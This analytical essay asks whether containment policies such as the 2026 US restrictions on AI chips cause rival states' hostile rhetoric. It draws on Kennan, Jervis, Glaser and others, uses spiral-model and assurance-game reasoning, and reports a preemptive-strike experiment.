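# Does containment provoke hostile rhetoric? Reactive and intrinsic hostility among rival states and AI companies

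## What is meant by containment, hostile rhetoric and reactive hostility

When one government tries to limit another's power, the other usually responds with angry rhetoric. Scholars of international relations have argued since the early Cold War about how much can be learned from this rhetoric. Some hold that the pressure frightens a rival that would otherwise be tolerable, and that its anger comes from fear. Others hold that the rival was already hostile and that the pressure merely gives its spokesmen something to complain about. A government has reason to ease off if it thinks its rival is afraid and to press harder if it thinks its rival is greedy, and a wrong guess either way makes things worse.

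A recent exchange shows how hard the guess is. On Monday 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. The department's stated purpose, quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), was to ensure that sensitive technologies "are not exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". By Tuesday evening Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) had carried the reply of Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who spoke of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (the latter is a complaint about American law reaching into other countries). An observer can learn very little about Beijing from this reply alone, because a government would object to losing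 the chips whether it feared for its safety or wanted to use them to dominate its neighbours.

### Containment, and the words that answer it

The term containment comes from the American diplomat George Kennan. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article signed "X", Kennan (1947) called for "a long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He wanted the United States to apply counter-force wherever Soviet pressure appeared, so in his scheme the containing side acts second, in response to the other's expansion. He wrote that the policy had nothing to do with "threats or blustering", because tactless gestures could leave the Kremlin unable to yield even when it saw good reason to. Kennan therefore already thought that the way a state contains a rival affects how stubborn the rival becomes.

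Readers have never agreed on what sort of counter-force Kennan had in mind. The columnist Walter Lippmann warned within months that the policy would tie the United States to military holding actions all around the Soviet periphery. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, a commentary on the article, Kennan was thinking mainly of economic and political pressure, and containment became military in practice. In *Mr. "X" and Containment*, the historian C. Ben Wright found military implications in Kennan's writings from the 1940s from the beginning. He reports that as early as 1942 Kennan believed air power made it feasible to guarantee the security of Eastern and Central Europe. Wright's evidence is probably better, since it predates the controversy and doesn't rely on Kennan's later explanations.

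People now use the word more broadly. In *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chen Hong of East China Normal University speaks of "technological containment". Business Recorder's *China slams US 'bullying' over new warnings on Huawei chips* reports that in May 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls "to suppress and contain China". American officials describe such measures as protecting national security. Containment can be defined as a sustained effort to limit a rival's power by denying it territory, allies, markets or technology. This definition covers both Kennan's use and the newer one without favoring either, and it excludes single sanctions.

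Kennan's containment stops a rival from expanding beyond its borders. The broader use also covers denying a rival technology, which can slow its growth at home even if it has not expanded anywhere. A government that could tolerate being kept out of neighbouring countries might resent having its own growth slowed much more.

Hostile rhetoric means public accusations, threats or denunciations aimed at a rival. It ranges from a stiff press briefing to a threat of war, and the Chinese statements of November 2026 are near the mild end. The term excludes hostile acts because words and acts often diverge. On 17 November, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" and asked for consultation in the same statement, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The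 Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported that a week later the same ministry extended its pause on curbs that would have kept gallium, germanium and antimony from American buyers. An analyst who counted only the words would have recorded a worsening quarrel that week, although the acts looked more like a truce.

### Security seekers, greedy states and the two models

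Theorists sort states by what they want. A security seeker wants to keep what it has, and expands or arms only out of fear. A greedy state wants gains beyond its own security. "Greedy" is a technical term that covers ideological missions as well as plunder. A security seeker may also seize territory, for instance as a buffer against invasion, so expansion alone does not show which type a state is.

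In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) explains why a state's type matters for policy. The standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence, which means building up military advantages, communicating resolve, and using economic and political measures to weaken the adversary. Dealing with an insecure state is less simple, he writes, because policymakers must consider the security dilemma, in which what one side does to be safer makes the other less safe, though neither wants to attack. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and game theorists often model the situation as an assurance game, in which each side would cooperate if it could be sure the other would too.

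In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Robert Jervis contrasted two general accounts of rivalry that reflect this distinction. In the spiral model, threats and pressure frighten a defensive rival and make it more hostile. In the deterrence model, concessions embolden an aggressive rival and firmness restrains it.

Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, a note for his course at MIT, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of. Van Evera defines a spiral as any self-feeding conflict, in which hostile behaviour by each side draws more of it from the other, and shows that such conflicts can have quite different causes. He calls a spiral caused by the security dilemma a tragedy, in which nobody has made a mistake. A state protects itself in a way that it knows will threaten others, expects them to respond with hostility, and sees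 no other way to be safe.

Other spirals are blunders. Some leaders believe that threats make people compliant, and when their threats produce hostility they conclude that the threats were too mild and make more. Other leaders do not notice that they are injuring anyone, so they see the response as unprovoked aggression. Van Evera's example is the United States in 1950, which failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping American troops away from the Yalu, the river between China and Korea. He reserves the name "spiral model" for blunders, though the term is commonly used for tragedies too. The distinction matters because better information can correct a blunder but may not stop a tragedy, in which two governments may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to stop.

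Van Evera also describes a case where the two models overlap. A state that has watched its rival make concessions may decide that the rival is cowardly and start to bully it. If the rival then fights back, appeasement has started a spiral. He expects such spirals to run slowly or fizzle out, because the bully knows what it is doing and learns from the first firm response that it misjudged its victim.

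### Reactive, intrinsic and instrumental

Hostility is reactive if it would fall substantially once the other side lifted the pressure. It is intrinsic if it comes from the rival's own aims or ideology and would persist without the pressure. Let H(P) be a rival's hostility under the present pressure P, and H(0) what its hostility would become if the pressure were removed. The reactive part is H(P) − H(0). H(0) is counterfactual, so only H(P) can be observed. The question is one of degree, since most real rivals' hostility will be partly reactive and partly intrinsic.

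The counterfactual definition concerns what would happen if the pressure stopped now, which can differ from what would have happened if it had never begun. Kennan's account of the Soviet Union illustrates the difference. The Bolsheviks faced civil war and foreign intervention soon after they took power. Over the next three decades, according to Kennan, the police and party machinery grew up around the idea of Russia under siege, and millions of people came to depend on that idea for their positions, "for without it they are themselves superfluous". If he was right, these people would have kept the hostility going after every foreign threat had vanished, even though real foreign provocation lay behind some of it. Under the definition, such hostility is no longer reactive. This seems right for a government deciding what to do next, since it can change only its present policy. How long to wait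 for hostility to fall remains a matter of judgment.

Whether hostility is reactive is also a separate question from what motivates it. Suppose a state wants to conquer its neighbours, resents their efforts to contain it, and would become less hostile if they stopped. Its hostility is reactive by the definition, even though its aim is conquest.

Instrumental rhetoric is hostile language used for its effect on an audience, whether or not the speaker feels threatened. Kennan thought that much Soviet rhetoric was instrumental. In 1924 Stalin defended keeping the army and the secret police by citing the danger of intervention from "capitalist encirclement". Once the Soviet government had declared that no capitalists remained inside the country, only foreign enemies were left to justify the dictatorship. Kennan traced the stress on foreign menace to "the necessity of explaining away the maintenance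 of dictatorial authority at home". The audience can also be foreign. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. When Guo said that the new rule ran counter to the consensus between the two sides, he may therefore have been bargaining.

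"Instrumental" describes the purpose of hostile rhetoric, so rhetoric can be instrumental whether the hostility behind it is intrinsic or reactive. One rival can easily show all three, as the Soviet Union does in Kennan's account. Its ideology taught that the capitalist world was an enemy, Nazi Germany and Japan did have aggressive designs on it, as Kennan concedes, and its rulers found the danger useful. He adds that these elements feed one another, since Soviet intransigence provoked a reaction abroad, and a man who treats the world as his enemy for long enough will eventually be right. Kennan was not a neutral observer, since he was directing the State Department's policy planning when the article appeared and had spent years arguing for a firmer line, but all three elements could be present even if he misjudged how much each contributed.

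### Cause, motive and remedy

People who argue about hostile rhetoric tend to treat three questions as one: whether a containment measure caused the rhetoric, whether the rhetoric expresses fear or ambition, and whether restraint would end the hostility.

It is often easy to tell what caused a hostile statement. In November 2026 the rule plainly caused Guo's remarks, because he was answering a question about it. That explains why he spoke on that Tuesday and about that subject, but it doesn't show whether his government would be friendly if there were no such rules.

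Fear and ambition are harder to tell apart, because both produce objections to the same measure. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else except perhaps Taiwan. If he is right, that is evidence of how strongly Chinese leaders feel, but the feeling could come from either fear or ambition.

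Restraint will calm a frightened rival if the pressure is what frightens it. Kennan's own papers contain a case where the fear had another source. In May 1945, as Wright recounts, he put Russian expansion down to the "age-old sense of insecurity of a sedentary people reared on an exposed plain", and wondered whether it would carry Russia on to the Atlantic and the Pacific. No American concession could have cured that fear, since by his account it began with nomadic raiders long before the United States existed. Restraint may also work on an ambitious rival, because a greedy state with limited aims may quieten down once it has what it wants. The objection in that case is to how much other states would have to give up.

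### Four tests

Nobody can observe the same rival both with and without the pressure, so an analyst has to rely on indirect evidence. Four checks give a partial answer: timing, proportion, relief and the private record.

The timing test is whether the words follow the measure, and it is most useful for ruling out causes. Stalin gave a speech on 9 February 1946 that many in the West took as a declaration of cold war. By Wright's chronology, the United States adopted its firmer line only that spring, so the firmer line cannot have caused the speech. But governments can see measures coming, so words that come first may still be a response. Another Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, warned against new chip restrictions on 13 November 2026, three days before the rule, according to UA.News' *China warns US against new chip export restrictions*, because American lawmakers were already calling for them.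 When words come after a measure, the schedule of press briefings may explain their date, and the date does not show the motive in any case.

The test of proportion is whether rhetoric becomes harsher as measures become more severe. This is hard to judge because officials use similar language about very different measures. In October 2026 Washington told its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's reply that the United States was overstretching national security, suppressing Chinese companies and harming their legitimate rights. Four weeks later Chinese officials used nearly the same phrases against the chip rule, which threatened a far larger loss. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply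 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The ministry did promise "necessary measures" in October and "countermeasures" in November, which might indicate a stronger response to the chip rule, but a count of denunciations would miss this difference. Even clear proportion would be consistent with a greedy state, which would also protest more strongly the more it stood to lose.

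The relief test is whether the hostile rhetoric subsides when the other side eases the measure. It comes closest to the counterfactual and so deserves the most weight, but clean cases are rare. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded some chip export controls and at about the same time warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law. China's commerce ministry denounced the warning as "unilateral bullying", Business Recorder reported. Because Beijing received a new restriction along with the concession, this case doesn't show that hostility survives relief.

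A fall in hostile rhetoric can also mislead. Kennan warned that Moscow would play down its hostility whenever it wanted something, and that some Americans would then announce that "the Russians have changed". Governments also tend to ease pressure when relations are already improving, so the easing may seem to have caused a calm that would have come anyway. If the rhetoric continues after a real concession, the rival may be hostile by nature, or it may doubt that the concession will last.

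The private record is what officials wrote and said when they did not expect the rival to hear, and it can be compared with their public speech. Fear that appears in both secret memoranda and speeches is probably sincere. But we can't tell from this whether the fear would fade if the pressure stopped, and leaders can come to believe their own propaganda. Kennan quoted the historian Edward Gibbon's remark on this point, that the step from enthusiasm to imposture is perilous and slippery.

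Private papers can also be inconsistent. Wright found that in September 1944 Kennan was writing that Stalin had replaced world revolution with a purely national foreign policy, but by February 1946 Kennan was again describing ideology as a main source of Soviet conduct. The test also applies to the containing side, sometimes with awkward results. In public in 1947, Kennan asked his government to stay "cool and collected", but in a list of rules that he drafted in the winter of 1945–46 and never used, he wrote that it should not fear unpleasantness or airing differences in public. Historians could make that comparison because his papers are now in a library at Princeton. The equivalent files for a rivalry still under way are mostly closed, so an analyst of Beijing's motives in 2026 has to rely largely on timing, proportion and relief.

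## How a restriction becomes a threat in the rival's eyes

A government that restricts a rival usually thinks it is taking a precaution. That precaution can gradually lead to a spiral of hostility, even if the rival only wants to keep what it has.

### From precaution to alarm

States have few harmless ways to protect themselves. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a person can put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets without threatening anyone but criminals. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain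 any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

The rival then has to guess the measure's purpose. Herz traced the security dilemma to the lack of a common authority above the groups involved. Without one, no group can be sure it is safe, and each prepares for the worst. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951). According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their mutual suspicion.

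Jervis illustrates the guesswork with Rousseau's stag hunt. All the hunters would rather share a stag than catch rabbits, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter may leave because he doubts another's self-control, or because he thinks someone else has such doubts. Voicing his suspicion, even honestly, can do some of the harm of a threat, because it gives the others more reason to expect him to leave and so to leave themselves.

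The rival then interprets the restriction in the worst way. In his 1976 book, Jervis observed that states often cannot infer motives from each other's forces and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls this logically flawed. If frightened and greedy states would take the same measure, seeing it should not change the rival's estimate of the other state's motives, so something else has to explain why suspicion grows.

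Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who modelled the spiral with game theory, offered an explanation in which the rival reasons logically. If the rival believes the first state knows it to be harmless, it will see greed as a likelier reason for the measure than fear. Glaser adds that the rival only has to think it possible that the first state knows it is harmless.

A restriction makes a rival more suspicious if the rival believes it is obviously harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival puts the chance that the first state is greedy at 20%. A greedy state would certainly impose the restriction, while a security seeker would do so if, and only if, it feared the rival. If the rival is certain that a security seeker would fear it, its estimate stays at 20% after the restriction. If it puts the chance of such fear at 50%, the estimate rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third.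 If it believes no security seeker could fear it, the estimate rises to 100%.

The rival then takes a countermeasure, which may look quite different from the restriction. States that depend on imports try to secure their wartime supplies, and Jervis counts this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. A rival cut off from a technology might stockpile it, build its own, or put pressure on a neighbour that makes it. In 1976 Jervis argued that states seeking the ability to defend themselves end up with too little security, because other states arm in response. Glaser notes that this argument explains why a state is less safe than it was just after its own build-up, but not why it should be less safe than before the build-up began.

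Finally, the first side becomes alarmed by the countermeasure, or merely by the complaint. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally agreed, and compared the treaty to a law that only burglars need fear. Jervis uses the exchange to show how one side can treat an objection as proof of guilt, because it assumes the rival knows the measure is defensive and so has no innocent reason to complain. Kydd's explanation attributes the same assumption to the other side, so each government believes the other knows it means well.

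MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's 1976 book, gives a psychological and a nationalist explanation for why governments think this. Policymakers believe circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows it. Schoolbooks written to build patriotism also leave out the harm a country has done to others, so its people see no reason for those countries to hold a grievance. The handout adds that some leaders expect threatened states to join the stronger side. Any of these beliefs can lead to the blunders Van Evera describes, which start the process again.

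### Two variables and four worlds

Many rivals never come to see a restriction as a threat. Jervis thinks whether they do depends largely on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which favours the offence when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

This affects both arms races and crises. Jervis reasons that when defence is cheap, each response in an arms race can be smaller than the build-up that prompted it. If 60 cents of defensive spending offsets a dollar of new spending by the other side, a $10 billion build-up leads to a $6 billion response, then a $3.6 billion one, and the race dies out at a total of about $25 billion. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, the responses grow to $12 billion, then $14.4 billion, and keep growing. In a crisis, an advantage for the offence also gives each side a reason to strike first.

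Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter more than the balance itself. In 1914 most leaders thought a quick attack would win. But trenches and machine guns favored the defender, and Jervis remarks that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

The other variable is distinguishability, or how far an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When the two look different, security seekers can recognise each other, and a state that starts to buy offensive weapons gives warning of its plans. Sceptics have long doubted that anyone can separate the two. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973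 without them. The British foreign secretary Sir John Simon answered such doubts by saying that practical people could recognise the clear cases even without a precise dividing line. Fortifications are mostly defensive, and so was Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for any army, including Russia's own, to supply an attack across the border.

Jervis combines the variables into four worlds.

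| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous. Even security seekers behave like aggressors. | World 2: a security dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look different** | World 3: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Aggressors give warning. | World 4: doubly stable. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

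He thinks World 2 comes closest to most of history and that Europe before 1914 resembled World 1. He also says that the Europe of 1900 to 1910 would have been in World 4 if its leaders had understood the technology they had. On his account, then, mistaken beliefs put these countries in the most dangerous world, when the weapons they had would otherwise have put them in the safest.

Shiping Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, calls the offence-defence balance "a theoretical hoax". That seems too strong, since the balance helps to explain why generals in 1914 were in such a hurry. But Jervis himself concedes that there is no simple way to measure it, and statesmen misjudged it before both world wars.

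Containment doesn't fit neatly into Jervis's scheme. A fort protects its owner without weakening the neighbour, but a restriction on trade or technology protects whoever imposes it by weakening the rival. The closest case Jervis discusses is the statesman who believes his country can be secure only if others are insecure, and Jervis considers the security dilemma almost insoluble when people think this way. Restrictions are easier to accept when they bind both sides. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, while the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so each gave up some ability to attack and gained some protection.

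A restriction's purpose can also be hard to judge. Jervis notes that governments worry more about a rival's new railway when it has no commercial value, since the rival would then want it only for military reasons. By the same reasoning, an export ban that costs the seller money will look strategic. But a strategic purpose can be defensive or offensive, and outsiders find it especially hard to tell which when the technology has both civilian and military uses, as AI chips do.

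### How much trust restraint requires

The assurance game expresses the rival's doubt in numbers. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

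This state is a security seeker because it prefers mutual restraint (3) to exploiting a rival's restraint (2). Its worst outcome is holding back while the rival races (0).

Let p be the probability the state assigns to its rival restraining itself. Restraint is then worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 0.5. Even a state that wants peace more than anything else will therefore race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race.

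Now suppose being exploited leaves the state with −2 instead of 0. Restraint is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2, which exceeds 1 + p only when p is above 0.75. The state has the same aims and is no more suspicious than before. It needs more trust only because a mistake would hurt it more.

Jervis makes the same point without the numbers. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours and couldn't wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in their domestic politics. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates wrote that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

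The thresholds are harder to meet than they look, because p is the chance that the rival will hold back, which requires the rival to be both well-meaning and trusting. Suppose a state is 80% sure its rival is a security seeker and expects a greedy rival to race. For p to reach 0.75, the state must be about 94% sure that a security-seeking rival would hold back. A government can therefore believe its rival is well-meaning and still race because it doubts that the rival trusts it.

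Containment can change the game by lowering a rival's payoff for being exploited. A rival with a trust of 0.6 would restrain itself under the first set of payoffs. If a restriction weakens it so much that its payoff for being exploited falls to −2, it needs a trust of 0.75 to restrain itself, so it starts to race. Its hostility is reactive because it would restrain itself again if the restriction were lifted and its trust were intact. However, the restriction has probably reduced its trust as well.

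The same game can also support the deterrence model. If exploiting the other side is worth 4 to a greedy rival, racing gives it 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p it gets from restraint, so no amount of trust will make it hold back. A restriction that cuts its gain from exploitation to 2 gives it the payoffs of the security seeker in the table, and it will then hold back if its trust is above 0.5. Whether containment provokes or restrains a rival therefore depends on which payoff the restriction changes most and on what the rival originally wanted.

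### The rival's motives, its view of the other side and its factions

The payoffs in such a game are fixed, but real pressure can change what a rival wants. Glaser (*Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, 1992) complains that analysts often overlook how military strategy affects the adversary's basic goals and its view of the defender's resolve. He was writing about weapons and military doctrine, but most of his argument applies to other kinds of pressure.

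Glaser treats greed and insecurity as separate traits that vary in degree, so a state can have one, both or neither. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but not insecure. Glaser thinks the most important case these models overlook is a state that is both. Pressure may restrain such a state's greed but make it more afraid, while concessions may reassure it but encourage its greed. A government would want measures that deny the rival gains without threatening its safety, and these can be hard to find.

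Fear makes a rival more dangerous even when the rival is also greedy. Glaser notes that insecure states are less willing to compromise, use more confrontational tactics in crises, and have more reason to start a preventive war. He allows one exception, in which a government deliberately makes a rival insecure to force it to do something, then offers relief in return for compliance. The offer works only if the rival believes that the relief will come.

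How a rival interprets pressure also depends on its view of the other side. In the deterrence model, the adversary understands that the defender has no greedy aims, so it can resent pressure without fearing for its survival. Without that understanding, it may see each new measure as a step towards its destruction. Some aggressors also fail to see themselves as aggressors. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes "neurotic Wilhelmine states", named after the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II, which forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it. The handout suggests that appeasement may be safer with such a state, since it will take firmness as an unprovoked attack.

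Glaser offers a reason a state might deceive itself this way. A government that is bad at evaluating its own policies may justify greedy acts as self-defence and come to believe the justification. It may also fail to notice that its greed provoked the alliances that now frighten it. In both cases its fear would be real, and a concession might relieve some of it, but the government would have brought much of the danger on itself.

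Glaser also argues that pressure or restraint can work by shifting power between a rival's domestic factions, without changing anyone's views. Most accounts of the spiral instead treat the rival as a single actor that learns from what others do. He cites Jack Snyder's suggestion that arms control talks could help civilians gain influence over Soviet defence policy, and Matthew Evangelista's argument that West European advocates of non-offensive defence influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's policy through Soviet civilian reformers. Pressure could presumably strengthen the officials who had always said that the outside world was hostile. If it did, the rival's hostility might outlast the pressure, much as Kennan expected in the Soviet case.

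### An experiment with Americans, Chinese and Japanese

Historians can rarely separate the fear of attack from other motives, but psychologists can try to isolate it. *War or Peace?* (2017) reports two experiments with a "preemptive strike game". The first used 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Each student sat alone at a computer and had 30 seconds in which to press a red button on the screen, knowing only the other player's nationality. If neither player pressed it, each American received $14. A player who pressed first received $12, and the other received nothing and could not retaliate. The Chinese and Japanese students played for comparable sums.

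Pressing the button costs a player $2 if the other would have held off, so it makes sense as protection, not as a way to make money. A player who cares only about money, and who expects an even chance of pressing first if both press, should hold off only if the other is at least 75% likely to hold off too. The threshold is the same in the harsher version of the assurance game.

Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese, and struck Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than other Japanese, and Americans 11 points more often. To the researchers' surprise, the American students treated all three nationalities alike. The Chinese students expected 46% of Americans and 45% of Japanese to strike them, compared with 34% of other Chinese. In all three countries, each extra percentage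 point in students' estimates of how many foreigners would strike them was associated with 4 to 6% higher odds of striking those foreigners.

The researchers then checked whether the strikes were defensive. They let everyone who had pressed the red button switch to a blue one, which ended the danger but cost both players the same small amount. In every pairing, most of those who had struck switched. Only 15% of all the Chinese students stuck with the red button against Japanese opponents, and 24% of all the Japanese students did so against Chinese opponents. These percentages include students who never struck, so the share among those who had struck was higher. Students in all three countries also said they would be unlikely to strike in an imaginary game where the other player had no button.

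In the second experiment, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about economic ties with China before they played. Those who saw the gloomier interview struck Chinese opponents 13 points more often than Japanese ones. Among those who saw the more hopeful one, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This is only tentative evidence that talk of rivalry makes people strike first. The difference between the two gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). The people who saw the hopeful interview had also struck less often in a practice round beforehand, though the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

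The emotions in the second experiment don't fit the theory neatly either. The gloomy interview made people angrier about China's rise (an average of 3.44 against 2.32 on a seven-point scale) but had no significant effect on their trust in the Chinese people or government. This anger helped to explain the strikes. The researchers still regard fear as the main motive, because participants said they would be unlikely to attack an opponent who could not attack them.

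Together, the experiments support one part of the spiral model, the claim that people with little wish to harm others will harm them if they expect to be attacked. They are much weaker evidence about containment, because no participant restricted another. The participants were also students and online volunteers playing once for a few dollars, whereas governments have advisers, can negotiate, and face the same rival repeatedly.

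### Unknowable motives and malign states

Offensive realists, who think the international system drives states to seek as much power as they can, object that a government can never know its rival's motives, and that those motives might change even if it could. Jervis concedes much of this. He writes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, and that a state that accepts the status quo today may become dissatisfied later. Glaser agrees that nobody can eliminate this uncertainty. By the offensive realists' reasoning, a government would therefore be safer if it weakened its rival now, whatever the rival turned out to want.

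Glaser answers that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst, since doing so can lead to overly provocative policies. The assurance game partly supports him. A security seeker needs a trust of 0.5 or 0.75, well short of certainty, and it can gain some of that trust from costly signals, which are acts a greedy state would lose too much by imitating. Changes of motive are also less dangerous when there is warning, which can come from inspections, as Jervis argues, or from weapons that take years to build. But the objection becomes stronger as the loss from a mistake grows. If being exploited means a loss of 18, the threshold is 0.95, and hardly any rivals trust each other that much. Offensive realism is most persuasive where a state could lose everything before it had time to respond.

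Tang accepts that spirals happen but objects that not all of them are security dilemmas. In his view, a security dilemma requires that neither side have malign intentions. He distinguishes motives, which are preferences over goals, from intentions, which are preferences over ways of reaching them. He calls a state malign if it seeks power or security by intentionally threatening others. He says relations between Washington and Moscow deteriorated in a classic spiral in the 1940s, but that this was not a security dilemma because Stalin's Soviet Union was malign. He also rejects the idea of defensive expansion because he thinks it erases the difference between benign and malign states.

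This is partly a disagreement about definitions. Jervis describes the French government of 1799 as attacking its neighbours in order to be left in peace. Tang would call its intentions malign regardless of what it feared. Randall Schweller holds that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state is present, while Glaser replies that greedy states can also want security. Tang's definition has the advantage of avoiding the mistaken inference that if two states are in a spiral, neither is an aggressor.

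The definition is less useful for predicting what would happen if the pressure stopped. Tang allows that Franjo Tudjman, who led Croatia as Yugoslavia broke up, may have become an aggressor because of the rhetoric and behaviour of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic, but insists that Tudjman was an aggressor all the same. Both claims can be true. A government facing such a leader would need to defend itself, but it would also want to know whether different treatment could have kept him from becoming an aggressor or might still make him less dangerous.

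## Why governments under pressure answer with hostile words

The students in the preemptive strike game never spoke to each other. The frightened ones pressed a button, and a frightened government can likewise arm or stockpile without announcing it. Hostile statements are risky because they can alarm neighbours, commit the government to a response, and tell citizens about an injury they might never have noticed. So fear alone doesn't explain why a government under pressure makes them. The government must also think that somebody will hear them and react in a useful way, and what we can infer about its motives from the statements depends a good deal on who that audience is.

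### Five routes from pressure to speech

The most obvious purpose of hostile words is to deter the rival. A president or ministry warns the other government that it will retaliate against some step, such as a blockade or a wider embargo. A North Korean statement issued just before a military exercise could be such a warning. The government issuing the warning need not be frightened, because a greedy state also wants its rivals to keep out of the way, but it must care whether the rival takes the step.

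A government may instead be talking to its own citizens. Sometimes they are already angry, and officials respond to that anger. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* describes this as the bottom-up view of Chinese policy, in which official statements cater to popular nationalism. On the rival top-down view, the Central Propaganda Department manipulates public opinion as a tool of policy. Officials might, for instance, stir up anger to distract people from unemployment or rising prices. The usual test for such diversion is whether harsh words follow bad economic news rather than foreign measures. This test works poorly under containment, because sanctions and export bans can cause the bad economic news.

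Hostile words can also serve one faction against another. A general who wants a larger budget, or a ministry that hopes to build substitutes for banned imports, has reason to keep warning of foreign danger. They are addressing their own leadership, and an easing of pressure would hurt their interests, so they may denounce a concession as a trick. Outsiders can easily mistake these statements for a message to them. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* lists factional struggle among the possible explanations for a wave of state-led outrage in China, along with a bluff, a diversion from problems at home and a credible sign that the leadership is serious.

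Third countries are another audience. A diplomat posted abroad may denounce a restriction to persuade the host government not to join it. The diplomat will probably appeal to law and fairness, since a country that isn't under pressure has little reason to share the diplomat's fear.

Finally, some hostile words are routine. A spokesman asked about a new measure needs an answer that day, and the safest answer is whatever the ministry said last time. The stock Chinese replies to American chip rules look like this. They reflect a ministry's settled position but reveal very little about how anyone there feels, and a change in the wording can be more informative than the wording itself.

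If one of these purposes predominates, the four tests should come out roughly as follows.

| Purpose | Speaker and audience | Timing | Proportion | Relief | Private record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning the rival off** | Leaders and ministries, to the rival government | Words come before the feared step | Words get firmer and more specific as the stakes rise | Words stop when the rival holds back | Officials discuss what to do if the warning fails |
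| **Satisfying an angry public** | Spokesmen and state media, to citizens | Words follow events that the public has heard about | Harshness tracks publicity more than damage | Words fade with public attention, even if the measure stays | Officials worry about opinion and may quietly reassure the rival |
| **Strengthening a faction** | Generals, ministries or party figures, to the leadership | Words cluster around budgets and appointments | Harshness differs from speaker to speaker | Words continue, and some speakers attack the concession | Officials cite the foreign danger when they ask for money or posts |
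| **Appealing to third countries** | Diplomats, to foreign governments and publics | Words cluster around votes, summits and visits | Harshness depends on the host country's sympathies | Words continue while the host might still join the other side | Instructions discuss third countries more than the rival |
| **Repeating formulas** | Spokesmen, to whoever asks | Words come at the next briefing | Large and small measures get the same phrases | Words stop when the questions stop | Officials circulate standard answers with little discussion |

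These predictions are loose, and a single statement can serve several purposes. This complicates the relief test most. Warnings should stop soon after the pressure does, but a faction may continue its hostile rhetoric for years. A government that eases a restriction might therefore hear no change in tone even though the rival has become less afraid.

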